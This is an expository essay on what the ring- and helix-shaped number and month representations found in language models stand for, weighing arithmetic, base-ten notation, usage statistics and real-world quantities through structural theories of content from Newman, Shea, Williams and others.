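# Whether the number structure learned by language models mirrors arithmetic or the statistics of text about numbers

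## Number vectors and the four structures they might mirror

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It turns every word or numeral into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Plotted as points, the names of the months form a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes such circles for months and days of the week in two openly available models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Numbers and years instead lie along a curved line, in order from small to large or from early to late. The line also bends back and forth because parts of the vectors repeat at regular intervals.

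It is unclear what the circle and the line represent. The circle may represent time, since months follow one another around the year, but it may also reflect how people write about months. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that months close together in the year appear in the same passages more often than months far apart. A model could learn this pattern from text without learning anything about time. Similarly, the line of numbers may represent size, but people write small numbers far more often than large ones, so sorting numbers by frequency would produce much the same line.

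### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or short runs of digits from a fixed list. The tokenizer of Llama-3, a family of models from Meta, gives each integer from 0 to 999 its own token, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Convergent Evolution*. Longer numerals take several tokens. The limit varies by model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that the last single-token integer is 361 for GPT-J and 557 for Pythia-6.9B, two older open models.

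The model receives each token only as a position in the tokenizer's list. The position for 47 doesn't encode its digits, so it doesn't show that 47 and 48 begin with the same digit. Any similarity between the vectors for 47 and 48 comes from training.

The model stores one vector for each token, called the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. For example, "May" starts from the same embedding in "May I come in?" and "the first of May". The model then passes its vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. Part of what a layer adds depends on the tokens that came earlier in the text, so a vector from a later layer can distinguish the month from the verb. Some claims about number geometry concern embeddings and others concern later-layer vectors, which may have a different shape.

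The embeddings are random before training, and nobody programs in the order of the integers or the length of the year. Training adjusts the model in a very large number of small steps, each of which makes the token that came next in some text slightly more probable.

### Reading a shape off the vectors

Researchers can't view a space with thousands of dimensions directly, so they project it onto two or three. The principal components of a set of points are the directions in which the points spread out most, and a plot along the first two or three keeps as much of that spread as a projection of that size can. The months circle is a plot of this kind, with twelve points and a curve that the researcher draws through them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, stress that only interpolation determines what lies between the observed points. Time is continuous from the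 middle of April to the middle of May, but there is no month name between April and May, so whether the gap between their points contains anything is relevant to what the circle represents.

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts one property from a vector. To build one for evenness, a researcher uses the vectors of some numbers to fit a weighted sum of coordinates that separates even from odd, then tests the formula on numbers left out of the fitting. The even numbers are the simplest example of a residue class, the set of numbers that leave the same remainder on division by a given number. Similarly, 3, 13 and 23 belong to the same residue class for division by ten. A successful probe shows that the information is in the vectors and easy to extract, but it does not show that the model itself extracts it.

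The repeating components of the number line have a name from mathematics. A Fourier feature is a part of a number's vector that varies as a sine or cosine of the number with a fixed period. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, gave such features a central place in the study of how models add. To look for them, one lines up the vectors v(0), v(1), v(2) and so on up to v(N−1) and computes, for each period T, the discrete Fourier transform

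$$F(T) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} v(n)\, e^{-2\pi i n/T}.$$

The squared length of F(T) measures how strongly the vectors rise and fall with period T. For numbers, periods 2, 5 and 10 stand out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark combine these pieces in one formula. They model the vector of a number a as a fixed matrix C applied to a short list of functions of a:

$$h(a) = C\,\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^{T}$$

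The first entry is a position on a line. Each cosine and sine pair is a position on a circle, which the number goes round once every T steps. A line and one circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with several circles a generalised helix, and they use periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only the first three periods, four small numbers have the following positions, with each position on a circle given as an angle.

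| Number | Line | Circle of period 2 | Circle of period 5 | Circle of period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 180° | 144° | 252° |
| 8 | 8 | 0° | 216° | 288° |
| 12 | 12 | 0° | 144° | 72° |
| 17 | 17 | 180° | 144° | 252° |

The angle for 7 on the circle of period 10 is seven tenths of a full turn, or 252°. On the circle of period 5, seven steps make one full turn and two fifths of another, which leaves 144°. The circle of period 2 has only two positions, one for even numbers and one for odd. The numbers 7 and 17 have the same position on all three circles and differ only on the line. The numbers 7 and 12 share a position on the circle of period 5 and are opposite each other on the other two. A rough position on the line plus an exact position on the circles is enough to identify a number, much as "about fifteen, and it ends in 7" is enough to identify 17.

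Adding two numbers also corresponds to adding their angles on each circle. On the circle of period 10, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. These add to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 15. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) states formally that, for a closely related encoding, the map from numbers to sines and cosines is a homomorphism, meaning that combining the codes of two numbers gives the code of their sum.

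The rule about angles holds for circles of any period, including 3, 7 or 113, so it is weaker evidence that the vectors mirror arithmetic than it first appears. The periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide ten, which matters because people write numbers in base ten. Even period 2 is not clearly arithmetical. Whether a number is even doesn't depend on notation, but one can tell from the last digit in base ten and not in base three.

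### The four candidates

Four structures could lie behind patterns like these. Each is a candidate target, that is, something that a model's number geometry might represent.

The first, arithmetic structure, consists of the natural numbers with their order, successor, addition and multiplication. This structure does not depend on notation. The number 7 follows 6 whether the two are written in Roman numerals as VII and VI or stored in binary as 111 and 110.

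The numeral system is the notation, here mostly base ten, as the tokenizer splits it. In base ten, the numeral gains a digit at ten and its last digit returns to 0. In base eight, this happens at eight, which is written as 10. Numerals also have a kind of closeness that doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) measures it by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. The strings 100 and 200 are one change apart, while 199 and 200 are three changes apart even though the numbers are consecutive.

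Usage statistics describe how often number words and numerals occur in text, and which other words and numbers they occur with. Dehaene and Mehler (1992), in *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, report that frequency falls as numbers grow, with local rises at 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. Writers use 50 more often than 49, which is a fact about usage rather than arithmetic or notation. Many prices end in 9, so 49 might well be more common than 50 in a collection of price tags, but 50 would still follow 49 and both would still have two digits.

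The last structure is that of the described quantities, the things in the world that people use number and calendar words to talk about, such as dates, ages, prices and seasons. December would be cold in the north and warm in the south even if nobody wrote about it. These things differ a good deal in structure. Woodin and Winter, in *Numbers in Context*, distinguish numbers that count or measure, numbers that give a place in a sequence, and numbers that only identify. Counts of eggs can be added, page numbers have an order but no meaningful sum, and the numbers on players' shirts show neither order nor amount.

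A structural correspondence maps one set of items to another so that relations among the first match relations among the second. For example, if adjacency on the months circle always matches adjacency in the calendar, the circle corresponds to the calendar in that respect. But a single pattern can correspond to several candidate structures at once.

| Pattern in the vectors | Arithmetic structure | Numeral system | Usage statistics | Described quantities |
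|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in order along a line | Order of the natural numbers | Longer numerals, and higher leading digits, come later | Frequency falls as numbers grow | Amounts, ages and prices run from low to high |
| Numbers on a circle of period 10 | Remainder on division by ten | Last digit | Frequency rises at round numbers | Decades; coins and packs that come in tens |
| Months on a circle | Remainder on division by twelve | Weak: dates number the months 1 to 12, which does not close up | Months close in the year occur together | The cycle of the seasons |

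Resemblance is cheap, in other words, and a row of this table does not choose among its own cells.

### Why text runs them together

How people write about numbers and dates depends partly on what numbers and dates are, so usage statistics contain structure from the other three candidates. This makes it hard to settle the matter by checking which structure the training text contains.

The inheritance is easiest to see with the seasons. Karkada and colleagues note that "ski" goes with winter, so it appears near "December" more often than near "August", while the reverse is true of "beach". They treat the time of year as a hidden variable that affects many words at once. In this account, the statistics of month names are cyclic because the year is cyclic. A model that copied only those statistics would still end up with vectors that correspond to the calendar.

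Notation also shapes how people use numbers. *On Round Numbers* (Jansen and Pollmann, 2001) relates roundness to three properties called 10-ness, 2-ness and 5-ness, and the same three numbers are the prominent periods in the models' vectors. This match is consistent with the vectors reflecting a preference for round numbers, or with both the vectors and the preference reflecting base ten. Notation also affects the quantities that text describes, since people who count in tens mint coins of 10, 20 and 50 and celebrate fiftieth birthdays.

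Arithmetic may itself affect how often people use a number. According to the preprint *The compositional nature of number concepts*, this frequency varies with how simply the number breaks down into smaller parts. Larger numbers are generally used less often, and Dehaene and Mehler consider four explanations: artefacts of sampling, regularities of notation, biases in the environment, and limits on how human minds represent number. The second would attribute the decline to the numeral system and the third to the quantities people describe. The fourth would attribute it to human psychology, which is not one of the four candidate structures but influences what people write about the world.

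So saying that a model's number vectors "come from text statistics" settles little about what they represent. A model that learns only from text has no other source, and the statement would be true whether its vectors represented sums, digits, word frequencies or the seasons. What a pattern represents is a separate question from where it came from, although evidence about its origin can bear on the answer.

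How a model uses a pattern may bear more directly on this question. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines whether structure in a model's representations implies structure in its computation, using questions such as which month comes six months after August. A program could answer by moving six places round a circle of twelve. It could also treat August as 8, add 6 in ordinary base ten to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both methods give the right answer, and a plot of the twelve month vectors could show the same circle in either case.

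## Why resemblance alone does not select a target

Even a perfect match between the ring of month vectors and the calendar wouldn't show that the vectors represent the year. A more exact definition of a match helps explain why.

### Kinds of match

Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a formal definition of structural correspondence, which comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Let V be a relation among a model's internal states and H a relation among some other items. The two correspond if some function f maps the states onto the items so that, for every pair of states,

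$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j)).$$

The double arrow means each side holds exactly when the other does. For example, V could be "lies to the left of" for points on a line, and H could be "is smaller than" for numbers.

An isomorphism pairs each item in one set with exactly one item in the other and preserves the relations between items. Doubling is an isomorphism between the natural numbers and the even numbers under addition. It takes 3 to 6, 4 to 8, and their sum, 7, to 14, which is 6 + 8. A homomorphism also preserves the relations, but it may send several items to the same place. Taking the last digit is a homomorphism for addition. It takes 17 to 7, 28 to 8, and their sum, 45, to 5, which is the last digit of 7 + 8. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 all go to the same place, as they do on the circle of period 10.

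Isaac (2019) stresses in *The Allegory of Isomorphism* that neither term has a definite meaning until someone states which relations the map must preserve. If only the number of items matters, the natural numbers match the fractions one to one. They don't match in order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions but no natural number between 2 and 3.

Vectors in a trained model match other structures only approximately. If the points for 1, 2, 3 and 4 lie at 1.0, 2.1, 2.9 and 4.2 on a line, they are in exactly the right order but only roughly evenly spaced. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured a similar irregularity for the months in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They measured how often month names occur together in Wikipedia text, then averaged over all pairs equally far apart in the year, which gives a perfectly regular ring. The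 ring accounts for 87% of the variation in the original measurements. The researcher has to decide whether that is enough to count as a match.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know almost nothing about it.

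Newman defines two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that related members always go with related members. The relations themselves may be quite different. A map of who knows whom in a group, with a dot for each person and a line between each pair who know each other, has the same structure as the group, though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

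Any collection with the right number of members can be given a certain structure. We can pair its members one to one with the members of the structure, in any way, and define a new relation that holds between two things in the collection exactly when the structure's relation holds between their partners. So if we know only that things have a certain structure under some relation or other, we know only how many things there are.

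*Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea, 2013) arbitrarily pairs the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 with Tibbles the cat, an orange, the sun and the Queen. The pairing gives the four things an order, in which the sun comes next after the orange because 3 is the next number after 2. Under this relation, the four things mirror the order of the first four numbers. In the same way, we can pair a language model's vectors for twelve random words with the months, and call two vectors neighbours if their months are neighbours. The vectors then form a calendar ring, wherever they lie in space.

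Newman's objection applies to claims that some relation exists, without saying which. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes this reading of Russell, on which we know only how many objects there are, from one on which we know the structure of the relations between them. The second kind of knowledge is far from trivial. Researchers who study month vectors also usually make a more specific claim, because they choose a relation between vectors, such as closeness in a plot of the first two principal components, and compare it with a relation between months, such as being adjacent in the year.

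Shea points out that requiring a match between two relations chosen beforehand is very demanding. There are 479,001,600 ways to pair twelve vectors with twelve months. If both sets form rings, only 24 of these pairings pair neighbouring vectors with neighbouring months, so a random pairing would do this about once in twenty million attempts. The months circle is therefore a real finding about the vectors, and Newman's objection doesn't make it trivial.

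### Restricting the relations

The usual reply to Newman is to rule out invented relations. Newman anticipated this and called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between certain objects, as with a relation defined by a list. But he showed that real relations with the desired structure are also easy to find. For example, "has a name from a different alphabet" is a real relation, and we can give it that structure by choosing the objects' names suitably. His opponent would then have to separate important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no way to do this when we know only which objects a relation holds between.

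According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Melia and Saatsi later proposed using naturalness and causal significance to decide which relations count. "Heavier than" is a natural relation, while "heavier than on weekdays and lighter than at weekends" is not. This helps more with language models than it did with Russell's unperceived world, because researchers can inspect the model. The directions and lengths of vectors affect what the model computes, but the invented ring of random words does not.

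But the restriction does little to help us choose between the four candidates, because none of them relies on a contrived relation. Size, numeral length, frequency of use and price can all put 7 and 43 in the same order.

Ranking the candidates by naturalness could also give the wrong answer. How often two words appear near each other in a particular collection of web pages is hardly a natural relation, and no science of the seasons would need it, but language models learn from such facts. Demopoulos argued against Melia and Saatsi that theories can also make significant claims about unnatural relations, and usage statistics are a good example.

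Causal significance favours usage statistics as the target, since training on text shapes the vectors, and counts against arithmetic, since numbers don't cause anything. But it doesn't rule out the quantities that text describes. The seasons, for example, shape the statistics of month names, so they are also among the causes of the vectors.

If the vectors match the statistics of month names, and those statistics match the calendar, then the vectors also match the calendar. Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a match between a model and the world could therefore be a side effect of a match between the model and the statistics of text. Williams's example is colour words. Their vectors partly mirror the similarities between colours, but the model may be relying only on how people use words like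 "turquoise" and "navy".

Very small structures are especially easy to match, even when the relations are real physical ones. Artiga describes a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a bat's ultrasound is present. If the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary noise, then the cell's two states correspond structurally to the two kinds of sound. The circle of period 2 also has only two positions, so it can match any division of numbers into two alternating groups.

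### Symmetry

A symmetry of a structure is a way of rearranging its items that preserves all its relations. If a structure has 24 symmetries, anything isomorphic to it matches it in 24 equally good ways.

The natural numbers with the successor relation have only the trivial symmetry, which leaves every number in place. Zero is the only number that doesn't follow another, so it can't move. One must then stay in place because it follows zero, as must every later number in turn. The integers under addition have one more symmetry, which swaps every n with −n. It turns 3 + 4 = 7 into −3 + −4 = −7, which is also true. Adding multiplication removes this symmetry, because 3 × 4 = 12 would become −3 × −4 = −12, which is false.

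A ring of twelve items has 24 symmetries, whatever the items are, because it can start at any of twelve places and run in either direction. Newman mentions four people who each know exactly two of the others, and notes that they form a ring whoever they are. The same ring of twelve fits the months, the hours on a clock face and the twelve pitch classes of Western music, which run from C to B and then return to C an octave higher.

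The number of symmetries depends on which relations one compares, as the following table shows. The counts include the trivial symmetry.

| Items | Relations to preserve | Symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers | Successor | 1 |
| Natural numbers | Multiplication only | Infinitely many |
| Integers | Addition only | 2 |
| Integers | Addition and order | 1 |
| Ring of twelve | Being neighbours | 24 |
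| Ring of twelve | Coming next | 12 |
| Ring of twelve | Coming next, with a marked start | 1 |

For instance, if we swap 2 and 3 in every number's prime factorisation, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 changes places with 18 = 3 × 3 × 2. This swap keeps every correct multiplication correct, but it does not preserve order or addition.

The direction of time distinguishes the next month from the previous one, but co-occurrence does not, since March appears near April exactly as often as April appears near March. Storan and colleagues also treat the choice of a first month as arbitrary in their group-theoretic account of such rings. The same items can even form two different rings. Pitch classes, for example, can be arranged in semitones, which puts C between B and C sharp, or in the circle of fifths, which puts C between F and G. Vectors for the notes could match one ring closely and the other badly.

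Each vector in a language model comes with a word, but the word doesn't select a single target either. The vector for "March" belongs with March, and this rules out 23 of the 24 ways to match the months. The word rules these out, not the resemblance, and it fits several candidates equally well. March is a month in which certain things happen, the number 3 in a written date, and a word with its own pattern of use. The word doesn't even settle whether the ring matches the northern or the southern cycle of seasons.

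### What a logarithmic line preserves

Lines raise the same difficulty as rings. On a line that places each number at its base-ten logarithm, 10, 20 and 40 lie at about 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. The numbers are in the right order, but the two gaps are equal even though 40 is twice as far from 20 as 10 is, because the line turns equal ratios into equal distances. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, the line preserves multiplication but not addition.

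So a logarithmic line does match part of arithmetic structure, but usage could produce the same spacing. Suppose that the frequency of a number n in text falls as a power of its size, so that f(n) = c/n^s for some constants c and s. Then

$$\log f(n) = \log c - s \log n,$$

and arranging numbers by the logarithm of their frequency gives a logarithmic line in reverse. If s is 1, people write 10 twice as often as 20, and 20 twice as often as 40. Real usage is less smooth, with peaks at round numbers, but it could still compress large numbers in roughly this way.

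The other candidates can also produce logarithmic spacing. Numerals gain a digit at 10, 100 and 1,000, which are equally spaced on a logarithmic line. Savings that grow at a fixed interest rate take as long to go from £10 to £20 as from £20 to £40, which are also equal distances on that line. So finding that a model spaces numbers logarithmically isn't enough to identify the source.

Resemblance may not even show that the spacing itself represents anything. In the brain, similar firing rates can represent similar numbers of items. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea (2023) argues that this kind of organisation, in which similar states have similar contents, differs from structural representation.

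### Choosing the closest fit

The candidates differ in detail, but which one fits the vectors best depends partly on how one measures distance. Suppose a helix combines a line and a circle of period 10, with numbers one unit apart along the line. If the circle has a radius of 5, the point for 7 is about 3.2 units from 8 and 10 units from 17, so it is closer to the next number. If the radius is 20, 8 is about 12.4 units away and 17 is still 10 units away, so 7 is closer to a number with the same last digit. A linear probe can turn one helix into the other by rescaling the coordinates as part of its fitting.

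The range of numbers tested also matters. From 1 to 1,000, the correlation between numbers and their logarithms is about 0.87. From 90 to 99 it is about 0.9999, so a little noise would hide the difference between a linear scale and a logarithmic one. Both scales put the numbers in the same order, so comparing only the order of the points cannot distinguish them over any range.

The best fit may also change from layer to layer. Vectors in early layers might fit the order of the numbers best, while vectors near the output fit the frequency of the likely next token. Resemblance alone doesn't determine which layer to use. Comparisons can also be unfair because researchers know the order of the numbers exactly but can only estimate usage from a sample of text. A noisy estimate of usage may fit worse than an exact mathematical pattern even if usage shaped the vectors.

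Even a perfect resemblance may have nothing to do with how a system works. Williams repeats an example of Shea's in which neurons differ slightly in colour, and the differences happen to mirror relations between things around the person. The colours represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Williams also imagines a frog whose brain does respond to distances between patterns of neural activity, and these distances happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. That match doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies, however close it is. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), Shea observes that many clear isomorphisms play no part in how a system uses its representations, and proposes that an isomorphism helps determine what they represent only if the system exploits it.

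## What structural theories of content assign

A representation's content is what it is about. Structural theories of content require that a representation resemble its object in structure and that this resemblance be used. According to Artiga, their central claim is that using a structural correspondence is part of what makes a mechanism a clear case of representation. The theories disagree about who has to use the correspondence and for what, so they can assign different contents to the same number vectors. None of these assignments would show that a language model has a mind. Morgan points out that even plants contain structural representations, and argues that mental representation must therefore involve something more.

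### Reasoning with a stand-in

A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths, because its scales place each number at a distance proportional to its logarithm. To multiply 2 by 3, one slides the 1 on the upper scale to the 2 on the lower scale and reads the answer, 6, below the upper scale's 3. The user learns about numbers by moving pieces of wood. The philosopher Chris Swoyer called this kind of inference "surrogative reasoning" in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* holds that every acceptable theory of scientific representation has to account for it. A doctor who draws conclusions about a bone from an X-ray is reasoning in the same way.

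If a researcher does the reasoning, all four candidates pass Swoyer's test. One researcher could extract the circles from Llama-3's number vectors and rotate them by hand to add numbers. Another could use the number line to estimate how often people write each number. Both would be reasoning successfully with the same vectors, but about different structures. The test would narrow the choice only if the model itself did the reasoning, and then we would need to know what its conclusions are about.

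Robert Cummins, in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), distinguishes a representation's content, which he takes to be whatever it is isomorphic to, from what a system applies it to. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses Cummins's example of a driverless car steered by a slot in a card. As the car moves forward, a pin moves along the slot and turns the wheels whenever the slot bends. With the right card, the car gets through a maze without hitting the walls. In a different maze it would crash, but the slot would still have the shape of the first maze. In Cummins's terms, the car would be applying an accurate representation of one maze to another.

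Suppose a model's number line matches the frequencies of numbers in text exactly but the integers only roughly, and the model uses it to add. On Cummins's view, the line represents the structure of the frequencies, and the model misapplies it to sums. This explains the model's errors, but it means that how the model uses a representation can't help us choose between structures with the same shape. The months circle, for example, would represent every cycle of twelve, including the twelve pitch classes. Saying that it represents the cycle in the abstract, which is a piece of arithmetic, would make arithmetic the content of any pattern that has a mathematical description, even one that comes entirely from word counts.

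### Resemblance that brings success

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie proposed in 2004 that physical relations among a system's representational vehicles mirror relations among the things they represent. A vehicle is the physical state that has the content, such as the ink in a written sentence. Williams notes that they also require the system to interpret its vehicles, or, as other theorists put it, to exploit them. On this view, what number vectors represent depends on what the model's behaviour is directed at. When a model answers "7 + 8" with "15", it may be responding to the number 15 or only producing the numeral. The first reading favours the view that the vectors represent arithmetic structure, and the second favours the view that they represent the numeral system.

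In *Structural representations*, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) call resemblance the "fuel of success". They rely on an interventionist account of causes, on which one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second. For example, the accuracy of a street map is causally relevant to a driver's success if the driver would get lost more often with a distorted map. They also distinguish structural representations from detectors, such as smoke alarms, which simply respond when something is present. A part of a model that responded to every even number would be a detector, while a structural representation would need a relation among several number vectors, such as their order around a circle.

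This approach works even though nobody can change what 7 + 8 is, because researchers can change how well a model's vectors fit arithmetic by moving the vectors. But the result depends on what we count as success. Making the vectors reflect more closely how often numbers appear in text might help a model predict newspaper text but make it worse at addition.

### Shea's conditions

Shea's main example of a structural representation is in the rat's hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation. Each "place cell" there fires when the rat is in a particular location. When the rat rests, cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, producing sequences that match routes through its surroundings. Shea supposes, with some support from experiments, that the rat compares these sequences and follows the shortest one that leads to food. The order in which cells activate one another then represents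 which places are near each other.

For Shea, a correspondence is exploitable if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles and the corresponding relation in the world matters to the system's tasks. It determines content if it also plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs those tasks. A task here is an outcome that the system can reach from various starting points and that some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has reinforced.

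The sensitivity condition excludes many obvious correspondences. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One could order the calls by how high off the ground each predator usually is, but this order represents nothing because the monkeys respond to each call separately. Similarly, if a language model had memorised every sum as a separate fact, its number vectors might form a perfect helix, but the helix would represent nothing because it would play no part in the model's answers.

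The psychologist Randy Gallistel allows a correspondence to count even if it exists only because of how a system interprets its symbols. Shea rejects this as too liberal. Under Gallistel's rule, a look-up table of sums could turn any set of symbols into a number line, because the answers in the table would supply the order.

Shea also requires the processing to relate several vehicles within one episode of behaviour. A honeybee's dance shows other bees which way to fly, and similar dances indicate similar directions. But a bee doesn't compare different dances to decide where to go, so Shea denies that the relation between dances represents anything. A model that reads "turn to page 7" may not need to relate the vector for 7 to any other number vector. It is more likely to need to when it reads "7 + 8" or "Is 7 more than 5?". The same helix may therefore act as a structural representation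 in some sentences but not in others.

The requirement of an unmediated role is the most useful for choosing between candidates. Shea explains it with a frog that catches flies. A cell in the frog's eye fires when a small black thing passes, and the frog's tongue shoots out. The cell's connection with small black things helps explain how frogs get food, but only if we add that small black things are usually flies. Its connection with flies helps explain this without that addition, so the cell represents flies, even though a black pellet on a wire would also set it off.

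By the same reasoning, a structure doesn't always represent what it matches most closely. Shea imagines that the firing of a rat's place cells matches differences in light between places more accurately than it matches distances. The firing would still represent distances, because light could help explain the rat's choice of route only through its connection with location. Similarly, number vectors might match word frequencies more closely than they match the integers and still represent the integers.

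### What a language model succeeds at

Williams applies these ideas to language models that deal only with text. To rule out matches with the world that are merely coincidences or side effects of text statistics, Williams first asks whether the relation among the vectors affects what the model computes. If it does, Williams then asks whether the model's success depends on how well that relation matches the relation in the world.

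Williams finds some evidence on the first question in work by Merullo and colleagues, in which models get from a country to its capital partly by adding a vector. But each relation needs its own evidence, since a model might be sensitive to the difference between two vectors without being sensitive to distances in general.

The second question requires a standard of success. A model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" has both answered correctly and predicted a likely word. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków with so little publicity that most people keep writing "Warsaw". If the model also keeps writing "Warsaw", it fails at naming the capital but still succeeds at predicting text.

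To decide which of these is the model's task, Williams follows Shea in looking at what training reinforced. The first stage, pretraining, reinforces accurate prediction of existing text, whether or not the text is true. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable tokens.

Many models are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the model's further training. If people prefer some answers because they are true, truth is one of the causes of the model's later behaviour. On this account, the model's tasks can then include giving true answers.

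The task alone doesn't determine the content of a model's representations. Suppose a pretrained model is continuing a text by someone who knows little geography. It might represent a country's real capital and then replace it with a plausible mistake, or it might rely directly on which countries and cities people mention together. Both methods could make the same token probable, so Williams proposes an experiment that would separately vary how the representations correspond to real geography and to these patterns in text.

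### From capitals and colours to numbers

The Kraków example has no exact parallel in arithmetic, because 7 + 5 can't stop being 12. But text can differ from arithmetic without any change in the facts. In discussions of George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, 5 often follows "2 + 2 =". A model that writes 5 there predicts the text well but gives the wrong sum. Williams similarly notes that people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

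People can change notation and calendars, just as they can change a country's capital. If everyone switched to base eight, 7 + 5 would still be twelve, but people would write it as 14. France reformed its calendar in 1793, introducing months with new names and different starting dates. So we can construct a version of the Kraków example for the numeral system or the months, but not for arithmetic structure.

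Williams's colour example raises a different problem. Turquoise looks similar to blue, which affects how people use the two words. People don't see the number 7, so it doesn't affect their use of words in this way. Shea grounds content in causal explanations of how a system came to perform its tasks, which seems to exclude arithmetic from the start.

Shea's discussion of the number sense offers a partial answer. People and many animals have a brain system whose activity increases with the number of items they perceive, whether dots, tones or flashes of light. They can use it to pick the larger of two collections and earn a reward. Shea concludes that this activity represents numerosity, or how many items there are. Unlike an abstract number, the numerosity of a collection can affect whether someone earns the reward.

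Text has numerosities too. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that learns to imitate people's telegraph messages from their patterns alone. They argued that it would not know what "coconut" means, since it has never dealt with coconuts. But it could come across three signals in a row, just as a language model can come across five letters in a word or nine items in a list. The model's answers can depend on how many there are. Such direct contact with numerosities helps explain only some uses of numbers, because most sums in text are about things outside the text or about nothing in particular.

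Arithmetic might also explain success without causing it. A teacher can't divide 23 pupils into three equal teams because 23 isn't a multiple of 3, and this is a good explanation even though the number 23 does nothing to the pupils. In one of Shea's examples, a child who memorises "one, two, three" acquires a new relation among the words, which corresponds to the successor relation between numbers and which the child can then use. If this example is legitimate, lacking causal powers isn't enough to rule arithmetic out.

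A structural theory could assign arithmetical content even though arithmetical truths never change. A signal can't raise the probability that 7 + 8 is 15, which is already certain, but Shea argues that a structural correspondence could determine content without raising any probabilities. For example, if an ant by chance left a trail in the sand that looked like Winston Churchill, someone could use the trail to work out the proportions of his face.

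### Usage or arithmetic

The best argument that the vectors represent usage statistics comes from pretraining, which compares the model's prediction with the next token in the text, not with the true answer. If textbooks consistently gave 7 × 8 as 54, training would push the model towards 54. Matching arithmetic therefore helps the model only because people usually write correct answers, just as responding to small black things helps a frog only because they are usually flies. By Shea's standard, the vectors represent usage, because matching arithmetic helps only by way of matching usage.

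Arithmetic may be the source of the regularity in text about numbers without being what the vectors represent. Supporters of the arithmetic view therefore gain less than it seems by replying that arithmetic explains this regularity. Schoolbooks and invoices do give 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 because their authors added correctly, not because they copied one another.

Sums that a model never saw in training are a more serious problem for the view that its number structure mirrors usage. The integers from 0 to 999 form 500,500 ordered pairs and 167,167,000 ordered triples whose sum is below 1,000. Some of these sums may never occur in the training text, so no count of past answers can explain how the model gets them right. If it does so by combining its number vectors, the match between those vectors and addition would explain its success.

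Shea's account of the number sense supports extending content to new cases. If someone learned with collections of many sizes but never with seven items, the level of brain activity for seven would still represent seven, because it belongs to the same systematic series as the other levels. Similarly, if a model learns a relation from common sums and applies it to rare ones, the relation should have the same content in both.

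However, usage statistics include patterns as well as separate counts. In text, when one number ends in 7 and another ends in 8, their sum nearly always ends in 5. A model could learn this pattern and apply it to numbers it has never seen together. But this defence of usage suggests that the model's structure may mirror the numeral system. A child can learn to add in columns by following rules for digits, and the rules work for new sums because base-ten numerals mirror the numbers.

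New sums also weaken the comparison with the frog. We can say what a fly is without mentioning small black things. But if nobody has written a particular sum before, we can only say what a writer would probably put next by working out the answer, so the supposedly more direct explanation in terms of usage depends on arithmetic. This argument doesn't apply to phrases like "24/7" or to the popularity of round numbers, where writers' habits are enough to explain the model's success.

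Later training favours arithmetic more clearly. Developers also train models on mathematics problems and use a program to check the answers. Common answers earn rewards in this training only because they are usually correct, so an answer's frequency in text now matters only through its correctness. Since answer keys and human raters can both be wrong, a critic might say that the model's real task is to match the key or please the raters. But if the key is nearly always right, correct addition explains the rewards across many problems, whereas the key only lists particular answers.

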